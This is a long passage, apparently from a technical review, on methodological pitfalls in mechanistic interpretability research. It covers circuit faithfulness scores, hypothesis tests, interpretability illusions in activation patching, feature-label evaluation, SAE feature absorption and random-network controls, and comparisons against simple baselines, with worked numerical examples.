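Researchers who remove an activation also have to choose whether to replace it with zeros, the average over many inputs, or the value from another input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show with a tiny network that this choice can change which circuit is correct. The network computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the value from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information and makes the connection seem essential.

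A mismatch in how activations were removed affected an earlier comparison of three programs that find circuits automatically. The programs swapped in values from other inputs, but the researchers judged them against a circuit defined by setting activations to zero, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit defined by the programs' own method, all three found it perfectly.

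### Faithfulness scores for whole circuits

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually disable everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier studies had done this in seven different ways. They then varied the method on the IOI circuit, the most studied circuit in any language model. Wang's team had reported a score of 87 per cent for this circuit, calculated by dividing its average preference for the right name by the full model's.

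The original test removed whole components, such as attention heads, although Wang's team had described the circuit as a set of connections between components. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, the scores rose substantially. In the version closest to what Wang's team had claimed, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Scores fell when the removal was applied at every word in the sentence instead of only at the positions the circuit specified.

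A score above 100 per cent means that the preference for the right name is stronger in the circuit than in the whole model. Something outside the circuit must normally weaken that preference, so the circuit does not fully explain the behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a score of 3.48 and another with 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match.

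Even the averaging method can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 per cent. But the circuit scores 75 per cent on the first sentence and 200 per cent on the second, for an average of 137.5 per cent. Wang's team used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures with the second.

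The averages also hid large differences between sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples. They found similar problems in two other circuits. They ask researchers to test a circuit as described in their own work, and to say exactly what they removed and what they put in its place. They do not recommend one method for every case.

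### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single percentage with three strict tests:

- Equivalence. On a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse. A circuit that did better on 700 of 1,000 inputs would fail, even if the two had the same average.
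- Independence. With the circuit disabled, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task, so its results should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality. Every connection in the circuit should matter. To judge this, the researchers added random connections, which they assumed were useless, and measured how much difference removing those made. They corrected for the number of connections they tested.

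They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from tiny networks that researchers had built from known programs. The other four came from trained models: the induction circuit, the IOI circuit, a circuit that completes Python documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit. The last one handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the next number should be above 73.

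| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The known circuits passed every test, which suggests that the tests do not reject good explanations at random. Induction did best among the four circuits from trained models, consistent with its reputation as one of the field's firmest findings. None of the four fully matched its model, but Shi and colleagues found that they were far from random collections of parts, and that two of them could lose a fifth of their connections with little effect, so they could be improved.

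Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than it appears, because the tests assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against that assumption. With a handful of inputs, almost any circuit would pass. A newcomer who reports a pass therefore has to say how many inputs the test used.

### Misleading directions

Many researchers now patch a single direction within a component's activations instead of the whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can produce an interpretability illusion. Makelov and Lange did the work through MATS, where Nanda is a mentor.

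They illustrate the problem with a network of three neurons. The first and third copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the first neuron has no effect. An input of 1 gives neuron values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from 5 along a direction that mixes the first two neurons equally. The two inputs differ by 4 on the first neuron and by 0 on the second. The patch spreads this difference over both neurons, adding 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changed the output by using a difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second neuron, which the network never uses. The result can still look as though the researcher has found where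 the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer in the desired way. They looked for a direction that carries the order of the two names, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the patch reverses the preference on average.

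In one layer where Wang's team had found no significant contribution, patching the trained direction reduced the preference by 46.7 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the model's output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the entire layer strengthened the preference for the right answer by 8 per cent. They found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

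They also gave an example of a sound result. They trained another direction in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, and got an effect of 140.7 per cent. The effect was 127.5 per cent after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads cannot read, and 123.6 per cent when they patched the whole residual stream at that point. The three effects were similar, so the direction probably carries the order of the names.

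### The reply from Stanford

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended distributed alignment search, which several of them had developed. They objected to the word "illusion" and showed that Makelov's check can reject good explanations. In the three-neuron network, everyone agrees that the third neuron carries the signal, and patching it changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But the third neuron's direction also has a part that cannot affect the output. With that part removed, as the check requires, the patched output is only 1.8, so the check would classify the third neuron as an illusion too.

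Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in their small example were somewhat artificial, because an equivalent description of the network would swap the roles of the two directions. They argued that the distinction means more in a real model, where swapping the roles would require mixing activations from different components.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the experiments. The patch with the 46.7 per cent effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that a patch can halve a tiny preference without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so three such patches together could change it. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov's team had made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by training a direction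 on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues said they would never endorse this design, because the direction could just learn to output "Rome". That criticism does not apply to the IOI experiment, where Makelov's team tested the direction on new names and sentences.

The two sides agree on more than the papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiments and also found that the layer in question carries hardly any information about the order of the names. They confirmed the result in the residual stream, where patching changed the answer about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent in the original. They also agreed with Wang's team about which two attention heads mattered most at that stage, although they found the information spread across many heads. Critics have therefore replicated the finding about where GPT-2 Small stores the order of the names. The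 check that Makelov and colleagues proposed is useful but fallible, so a beginner should also patch the whole component and see whether the results agree.

### Variation between runs

Even a sound method may find a different circuit when someone runs it again. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits change in GPT-2 Small and two versions of a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B. It studied a popular family of methods that estimate the importance of each connection and keep the most important ones. Méloux also co-wrote *The Dead Salmons*.

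For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original set, so that some examples appeared more than once and others not at all. They found a circuit using each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54.

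The average overlap was 0.56, but it was about 0.8 with freshly generated examples or reworded prompts. Circuits in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 Small, which is worrying for anyone hoping to use these methods on much larger models.

Changing the program's settings could alter the circuit more than changing the data. On the greater-than task in one Llama model, two settings of the same program produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits reproduced the model's answers almost equally well, differing on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs, so a researcher who ran the program once could have published either.

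Part of this variation comes from shortcuts the programs use to save computing time. But when the team measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small exactly, the effects still varied a good deal from one input to the next. A connection may matter more for some sentences than for others. The team also counted every connection equally, so the circuits could share a stable core even if their less important connections vary.

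Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers repeat their analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. For a newcomer with a small model and a fast program, the check takes some computing time and very little expertise.

### When several explanations fit

More data would make a noisy estimate more stable, but it cannot show which explanation is correct when the explanation is non-identifiable, meaning that several explanations fit the available kind of evidence equally well, however much of it researchers collect.

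*The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. A network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If B is disabled, A alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and B does the same if A is disabled. A, B and the circuit containing both therefore all have perfect faithfulness. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are the same size.

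A different experiment does help. Suppose the researcher gives the network a 0 but forces A to be 1. The network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A, which leaves only the circuit with both parts. The researcher knew which parts to force here. In a large model, backup parts may become active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments would reveal them.

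The problem is common in small networks that researchers can search exhaustively. *The Dead Salmons* cites work that found many incompatible explanations for the same toy network, and even for random networks. If a search can produce many explanations that pass the usual tests, publishing only the first one found tells readers little about the others. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole set, for example by writing that either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour.

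### The dispute over group multiplication

Two careful teams reached different explanations of how small networks perform the same task from group theory. One example of a group is the 120 ways of rearranging five cards, where "multiplying" two rearrangements means performing one after the other. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect.

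Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and effectively multiply the matrices. Mathematicians have long represented groups with matrices in this way, so the explanation was elegant and plausible.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2024) describes a different method used by networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five or six items. These networks had neurons that sorted rearrangements into families called cosets. One family might contain every rearrangement that moves the first item to third place. If the first input belongs to that family, and the second input moves the item in third place to fifth, the answer must move the first item to fifth place. With enough clues of this kind, the network can identify the answer. Both teams supported their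 explanations with experiments on the networks' internals.

Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and used it to bring the two accounts closer together. As a harder test, they turned their explanation into a mathematical proof that a network must reach a certain accuracy, without running it on every input. An explanation that leaves out something important will give a poor guarantee. Among the networks they trained on rearrangements of five items, their explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone.

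The earlier teams had each described part of the mechanism and presented it as the whole. More detailed work could settle much of the disagreement, so the problem was more incomplete explanations than true non-identifiability. It took three papers to get this far on networks with a single hidden layer, and the final explanation still gave no strong guarantee for more than half of those networks.

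### Stating the assumptions

In May 2026 Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, proposed a less demanding reform. They noticed that interpretability papers often make causal claims, such as that a circuit produces a behaviour, without listing what has to be true for the evidence to support the claim. They want authors to do five things:

- Say whether the claim is causal.
- Name the method that is supposed to establish it.
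- List the assumptions behind that method.
- Test at least one of them.
- Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu name three assumptions behind activation patching. The chosen components must account for every path by which the input affects the behaviour. The patch must not switch on a path that the model does not normally use. The score must measure the behaviour that the claim is about. Makelov and colleagues had already shown how the second assumption can fail, and Miller and colleagues how much the results depend on the score. Lin and Liu argue that authors should have stated such assumptions from the beginning instead of waiting for others to find the failures. They borrow the idea from economics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal claim so that others can challenge them.

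Lin and Liu have limited evidence that authors neglect these assumptions. One person read ten well-known papers and found no section devoted to them, although six of the papers discussed some. Two people then classified another 30 papers and also found no such section, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. They also disagreed about how much the authors had disclosed in 43 per cent of the papers. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately and say that their figures do not measure how common the problem is. Their proposal doesn't depend on those figures, and a newcomer could follow most of it by writing one paragraph.

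### The case against testing too early

The main objection to all these proposals is that strict tests would discourage exploration. Researchers studying a new kind of model often have no hypothesis yet. They try things, notice patterns and follow up the interesting ones, as Nanda tells beginners to do. If they had to correct for every plot they looked at, they would probably find nothing and might give up.

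The IOI circuit supports this objection, because it shows that an imperfect explanation can be worth publishing if it is specific enough for others to correct. The circuit failed all three strict tests, and its faithfulness score depends heavily on the method. A rule against publishing such circuits would have excluded it. Yet it gave other researchers detailed claims to check, and Wu and colleagues confirmed some of the most important ones. Makelov's team also relied on it to recognise that one of their own directions was misleading.

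The advocates of testing accept much of this. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and *The Dead Salmons* says its framework is not meant for exploratory work. The advocates object to researchers who find a pattern by exploring and then present it as though they had tested it. A researcher can avoid this by exploring on one set of examples, writing down the best hypothesis, and testing it on a fresh set with a null control. If the hypothesis fails, the researcher can still publish the pattern as a suggestion.

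Some critics of the statistical approach think better methods will make it unnecessary. *The Dead Salmons* replies that many of these methods are themselves statistical remedies, such as limiting how much a probe can memorise or testing an SAE on new data. However, researchers choose which formal tests to run, so someone who prefers a particular circuit can pick the corrupted input, score and replacement value that favour it. *The Dead Salmons* concedes that its framework cannot prevent this, and asks authors to report their choices so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

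## Whether feature labels describe what features do

Researchers usually label the parts of a circuit diagram with phrases such as "detects dates" or "represents legal text", and readers rely on these labels when they judge the explanation. But the labels can be wrong even when the circuit reproduces the model's answers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have made the problem bigger, because one SAE can have a million features. That is too many for people to study closely, so most are labeled by a language model from a handful of examples.

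### How a feature gets its label

The usual procedure is the same for neurons and SAE features:

- Run the model on a large collection of text and keep the passages on which the feature is most active, often 10 to 20 of them.
- Ask a person or a language model what these passages have in common. The answer becomes the label.
- Score the label, if at all, by giving it to a second language model that has not seen the examples. This model predicts which new passages will activate the feature.

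Each step can fail. The strongest examples may differ from the weaker ones, people and language models can find a pattern in almost any ten passages, and the new passages may be too easy to expose a bad label.

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a million passages, of which 2,000 are legal text. One feature is active on 1,000 passages. Its 20 strongest examples are all legal, so it gets the label "legal text". But only 300 of the 1,000 passages are legal, and the other 700 include safety notices and the rules of board games. Two measures describe the mismatch:

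precision = legal passages that activate the feature / all passages that activate it = 300 / 1,000 = 30 per cent

recall = legal passages that activate the feature / all legal passages = 300 / 2,000 = 15 per cent

Precision is low because the feature activates on many inputs that the label doesn't describe, and recall is low because it doesn't activate on many that the label does describe. Researchers often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here the F1 score is 0.20.

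Measuring only the share of a feature's activations that a label covers, or only the share of the label's inputs that activate the feature, is not enough to judge the label. The label "text", for example, would cover every activation of any language feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested both measures on two layers of an image network. When the researchers broadened a label to include extra inputs, the share of activations it covered never fell. When they narrowed a label, the share of its inputs that activated the unit fell only about half the time. The correlation between label and activation fell in at least 99 per cent of cases under both changes, so it is a safer single measure.

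If a researcher counts only the feature's 100 strongest activations, and 90 of those are on legal text, precision rises to 90 per cent. But recall drops to 90 out of 2,000 legal passages, or 4.5 per cent. The label is then fair only if the researcher states the cut-off and doesn't treat the lack of a strong activation as a sign that a passage isn't legal.

### One neuron, three meanings

The choice of text collection can completely change the label a researcher gives a neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked what songs meant. In Wikipedia passages, they began with the date of an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections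 would have found a clear pattern and labeled the neuron confidently.

The researchers then checked how common this was. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were a direction's strongest examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of 25 neurons and 82 per cent of 33 random directions, but for only 14 per cent of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. The patterns were therefore real, but they also appeared in directions that nobody had any reason to think meaningful. Across the four text collections in the study, each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns.

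Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the top sentences for a direction differ from one dataset to the next. The researchers advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

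*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why the illusion may be less of a problem for neurons that promote one particular next word: such neurons are more likely to behave consistently, and the top examples in that study came from at least two parts of a mixed text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation on only one kind of text. The BERT result also concerns neurons rather than SAE features, and researchers adopted SAEs partly because neurons mix several meanings. The BERT result shows that a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence for a label, but it doesn't show how often SAE labels are wrong.

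### Scores that miss the errors

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to guess the neuron's activations, then measuring the correlation between the guesses and the actual activations.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large text collection for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. In the terms used above, average recall was 64 per cent and average precision 50 per cent. (Huang and colleagues swap the two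 terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's behaviour.) One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also responded to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

The labels had an average F1 score of 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired them with random neurons, so the labels did contain information about the neurons they described. But the researchers tested only the best-scoring 0.6 per cent of labels, and even these missed half of what activated the neurons.

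A high score was possible because the scoring used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The invented "legal text" label would nearly always get ten out of ten on such a test. The top five passages are all legal, so the label correctly predicts that the feature activates on them. Only 2,700 of the million passages are either legal or activate the feature, so the chance that five random ones include any of them is about 1.3 per cent. If they include none, the label correctly predicts that the feature does not activate on those five.

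A fairer test samples passages across the full range of activation strengths. If a researcher draws 50 at random from the 1,000 activating passages, about 15 will be legal, so the label will be right about 15 and wrong about 35. Adding 50 silent passages, nearly all of which the label gets right, brings the score to about 65 per cent. This score reflects the low precision but is a poor measure of recall. Fewer than one silent passage in 500 is legal, so the test would rarely include a legal passage that the feature had missed. A feature that responded to just 15 per cent of legal text, and to nothing else, could score almost 100 per cent.

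Huang and colleagues also blame the labels' ambiguous wording. More than 30 per cent of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover only pizza toppings or all Italian food, and its precision and recall depend on which reading the tester chooses.

### Absorption

Low recall sometimes comes from SAE training rather than a poor label, because training can make a feature skip cases it would otherwise cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They studied it using spelling, where the right answer is known for every word, in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

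One feature appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A second feature, specific to "short", activated instead and served the same function for that word. Its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction, and disabling it reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than disabling any other feature. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, disabling it no longer had a significant effect.

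The SAE's loss rewards this arrangement. Take two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". The word "short" needs both. An SAE can switch on a separate feature for each, with a value of 1, or use a single feature that points halfway between them, with a value of √2. Both options rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty on feature activity differs:

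two separate features: λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

one combined feature: λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

Training therefore favours the combined feature, so the general feature stays off whenever the specific one is on. Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this result and confirmed it in a toy network with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's version of the more general feature failed to activate in those cases.

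"A is for Absorption" reports that in every SAE tested, including hundreds released by other groups, some features fail to fire on cases that a more specific feature has absorbed. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. The paper's measure counts only clear cases, so it probably underestimates the total. It also covers only first letters, so it does not show how often features for subjects like law have such gaps. The gaps matter most when a feature is used as an alarm. A "deception" feature with absorbed cases would not fire on the kinds of deception that have their own features.

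### Testing recall without a label

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps in features of every kind. One of the three was at a school and another worked independently. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new passages activated the feature. They left out the feature's label because, in early trials, adding an automatic description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. The descriptions were apparently too general.

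Of the features tested in an SAE with a million features, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9. Only 82 of these (6 per cent) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (under 2 per cent) on a fifth or fewer. To check that the failures were real, human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with its true examples, without knowing which passages were which. They rated 79 per cent of the failures "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83 per cent for passages that did activate the feature.

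These results are more encouraging than Chanin's, but the sample favoured simple features. Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare or needed more context than a short extract provides, which removed 79 per cent of the features in the million-feature SAEs. Average recall was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 92–94 per cent in those with about 65,000 features to 85–87 per cent in those with a million.

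The test also measures the feature rather than its label. If a feature labelled "legal text" responds only to clauses about liability, the language model will write more such clauses and the feature will pass, even though the label is too broad. Someone who wants to use the label still has to test it on wills, statutes and court judgments.

### Good labels for random networks

A label can also be accurate and still give a false impression of what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with random weights, the kind of null control that *The Dead Salmons* recommends. They automatically labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by "fuzzing". In fuzzing, a language model reads passages with some words marked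 and uses the label to judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. The researchers also ran a version in which each word got new random numbers every time it appeared. Its labels scored close to chance, so the test does not give high scores to everything.

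The difference between the two kinds of randomness explains the result. Random but fixed weights preserve some information about each word, as they did for the film-review probes, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word "contract", and the label "the word 'contract'" will be correct. Many features in the random networks were this simple. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied words, as one would expect of more abstract features, but the label scores did not reflect this.

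This experiment rules out one common argument, that high average label scores prove that an SAE has recovered what the model learned. It does not show that labels for trained models are false, or that SAEs find nothing that training created, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the second conclusion. An early version of their paper was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and the later title moves the emphasis to the metrics.

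### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the rebuilt activations. They trained three restricted versions on Gemma 2 2B:

- Frozen decoder: the directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns.
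- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
- Frozen encoder: the patterns that activate each feature stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

Korznikov and colleagues labelled 200 features from each version of the SAE and tested each label on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that did not. With one common SAE design, labels for the soft-frozen version were right 88 per cent of the time on average, against 90 per cent for the ordinary SAE. They conclude that current scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

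That conclusion is sound, but the closest match came from the least random version. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a very different one. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder could still learn a lot. Both decoder versions also left the encoder free to learn, and the encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what a label describes. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. Even those scores are less surprising after the BERT study, where random directions in a trained network produced patterns as often as neurons did.

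A second experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, three of four popular SAE designs reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore do its training task fairly well while learning features that match none of the true ones, and these can be labelled just as readily. Chanin later helped to build *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with 16,384 known features, which lets researchers measure the precision and recall of each SAE feature directly. However, a method that succeeds on artificial data may still fail on a language model.

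### Near misses

Random passages are mostly easy cases. A harder test uses near misses, such as a contract in plain English or a novel in which a character says "I rest my case". If the "legal text" feature activates on the novel but not the contract, it is probably tracking vocabulary.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the label "reasoning feature", which several earlier studies had given to features that were much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues selected the top 100 such features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into non-reasoning text. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 per cent of the features became noticeably more active, though some of the effects were small. In the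 main models, 23 to 66 per cent of the features showed a large effect.

They used a language model to test 248 of the remaining features. The model guessed what each feature detected and had up to ten rounds to write three texts without reasoning that activated the feature and three paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

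This is strong evidence against the labels in those settings, but the test is strict, since a persistent search might find six counterexamples to many useful labels. A comparison group of features with labels known to be right would make it more informative. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread over many features, or mixed with verbal cues within a single feature. They recommend treating such labels as hypotheses.

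### Intervening on the feature

All the tests so far concern what activates a feature. Finding out what it does to the model's output requires changing its value. Huang and colleagues did this by using activation patching on groups of neurons whose labels mentioned the same subject. If certain neurons represent years, copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the relevant words had far more effect, so the model did contain useful neurons that the labels did not identify.

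A failed intervention is ambiguous because other neurons may carry the same information. A successful intervention can also mislead, since strengthening a feature that detects the word "wait" may make a model write "wait" more often and produce longer answers, which could look like more reasoning. Ma and colleagues therefore gave little weight to their own small steering test, in which strengthening three features either lowered the model's accuracy or left it unchanged.

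Interventions also need baselines. Korznikov's team tested how well SAEs could be used to edit one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72, so success at such edits does not prove that an SAE has found the model's own features.

### Using labels from a public browser

Many researchers would say that nobody should take automatic labels literally. Despite their criticism, Huang and colleagues think GPT-4's labels can help people explore ideas about a model. Even if labels are right only half the time, a researcher can use them to narrow a million features to a dozen worth examining. But a browser such as Neuronpedia shows the label beside the examples that activate the feature most strongly, which are the ones most likely to fit the label. A newcomer can easily copy both into a post and present them as a finding.

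Before relying on a label, a newcomer should first find out which text collection and scoring method produced it, and then run some checks:

- Read about 100 activating passages chosen at random from all strengths. If 30 fit the label, precision is 30 per cent, give or take about nine points.
- Repeat this with a different kind of text, since a pattern may belong to the collection.
- Gather 100 varied passages that the label should cover, without using the feature to find them, and count how many activate it.
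- Look at which other features are active on the passages it misses. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend both measuring recall and intervening to find out whether absorption explains the failures.
- Write near misses, including texts that use the typical words without the meaning and paraphrases that keep the meaning without the words.

A researcher who claims that the feature affects the model's behaviour also has to change the feature's value and compare the result with an equally large change to a randomly chosen feature. Claiming that training produced the feature requires a random network as a control. Training another SAE from a different random start is useful too, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists instability between such runs among the known failures of SAEs.

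Most of these checks are quick. Ma and colleagues needed about an hour on one graphics processor to select and test 100 features with inserted words, and about two more hours to search for counterexamples. In the invented case, the newcomer would learn from an afternoon of reading that "legal text" is a poor label and find a better one, perhaps "text that lays down rules". They would then have to test the new label on fresh passages, because they chose it to fit the old ones.

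## Whether interpretability methods beat simple baselines

A feature can have an accurate label and still be useless in practice if a simpler method does the same job. In 2023, Casper asked for measured comparisons between interpretability methods and other methods. Several teams ran large comparisons in 2025, mostly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the SAEs usually did worse than the other methods.

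### What makes a baseline fair

Suppose a newcomer uses a model's activations to detect harmful requests and tests the detector on 1,000 messages, 100 of which are harmful. The detector classifies 92 per cent of the messages correctly. A program that always answers "no" would score 90 per cent, because 900 of the messages are harmless.

The gap of two points also understates what the detector does. If it catches 60 harmful messages and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones, it gets 60 + 860 = 920 right, whereas the program that always answers "no" catches nothing. Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector gets 1. Guessing gets 0.5, as does a program that gives every message the same score,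 however rare the harmful ones are.

A more useful baseline is whatever people would otherwise use. Suppose a detector built on a model's internals catches 60 harmful messages, and a list of fifty suspicious words catches 58 of them but also flags 40 harmless ones. The detector then catches two more harmful messages than the list. If a newcomer leaves out the word list, readers will credit the model's internals with all 60.

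The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new method. Suppose two equally good methods have scores that average 80 and vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2. A researcher who tries 50 versions of the new method and reports the best can expect about 84.5, while a single attempt at the baseline will score about 80. Researchers can avoid this bias by giving both methods the same number of attempts, picking the best version of each on one set of examples, and reporting its score on a separate set.

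Both methods should also have the same labelled data, and the researcher should not pick a task because it suits the favoured method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare their use of SAEs to having a hammer and looking for a nail. They found that the few clear wins for SAEs came mostly from niche or contrived tasks. One such task was stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), which an SAE probably represents easily.

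A missing baseline can make a true result look more important than it is. In 2024, researchers used SAE features to remove gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies. Deleting the gendered words from the biographies also turned out to work well, so the experiment did not show that an SAE was needed.

### SAE probes on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs make better probes. The two lead researchers did the work through MATS, with Nanda as senior author. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Google's Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on a Llama model.

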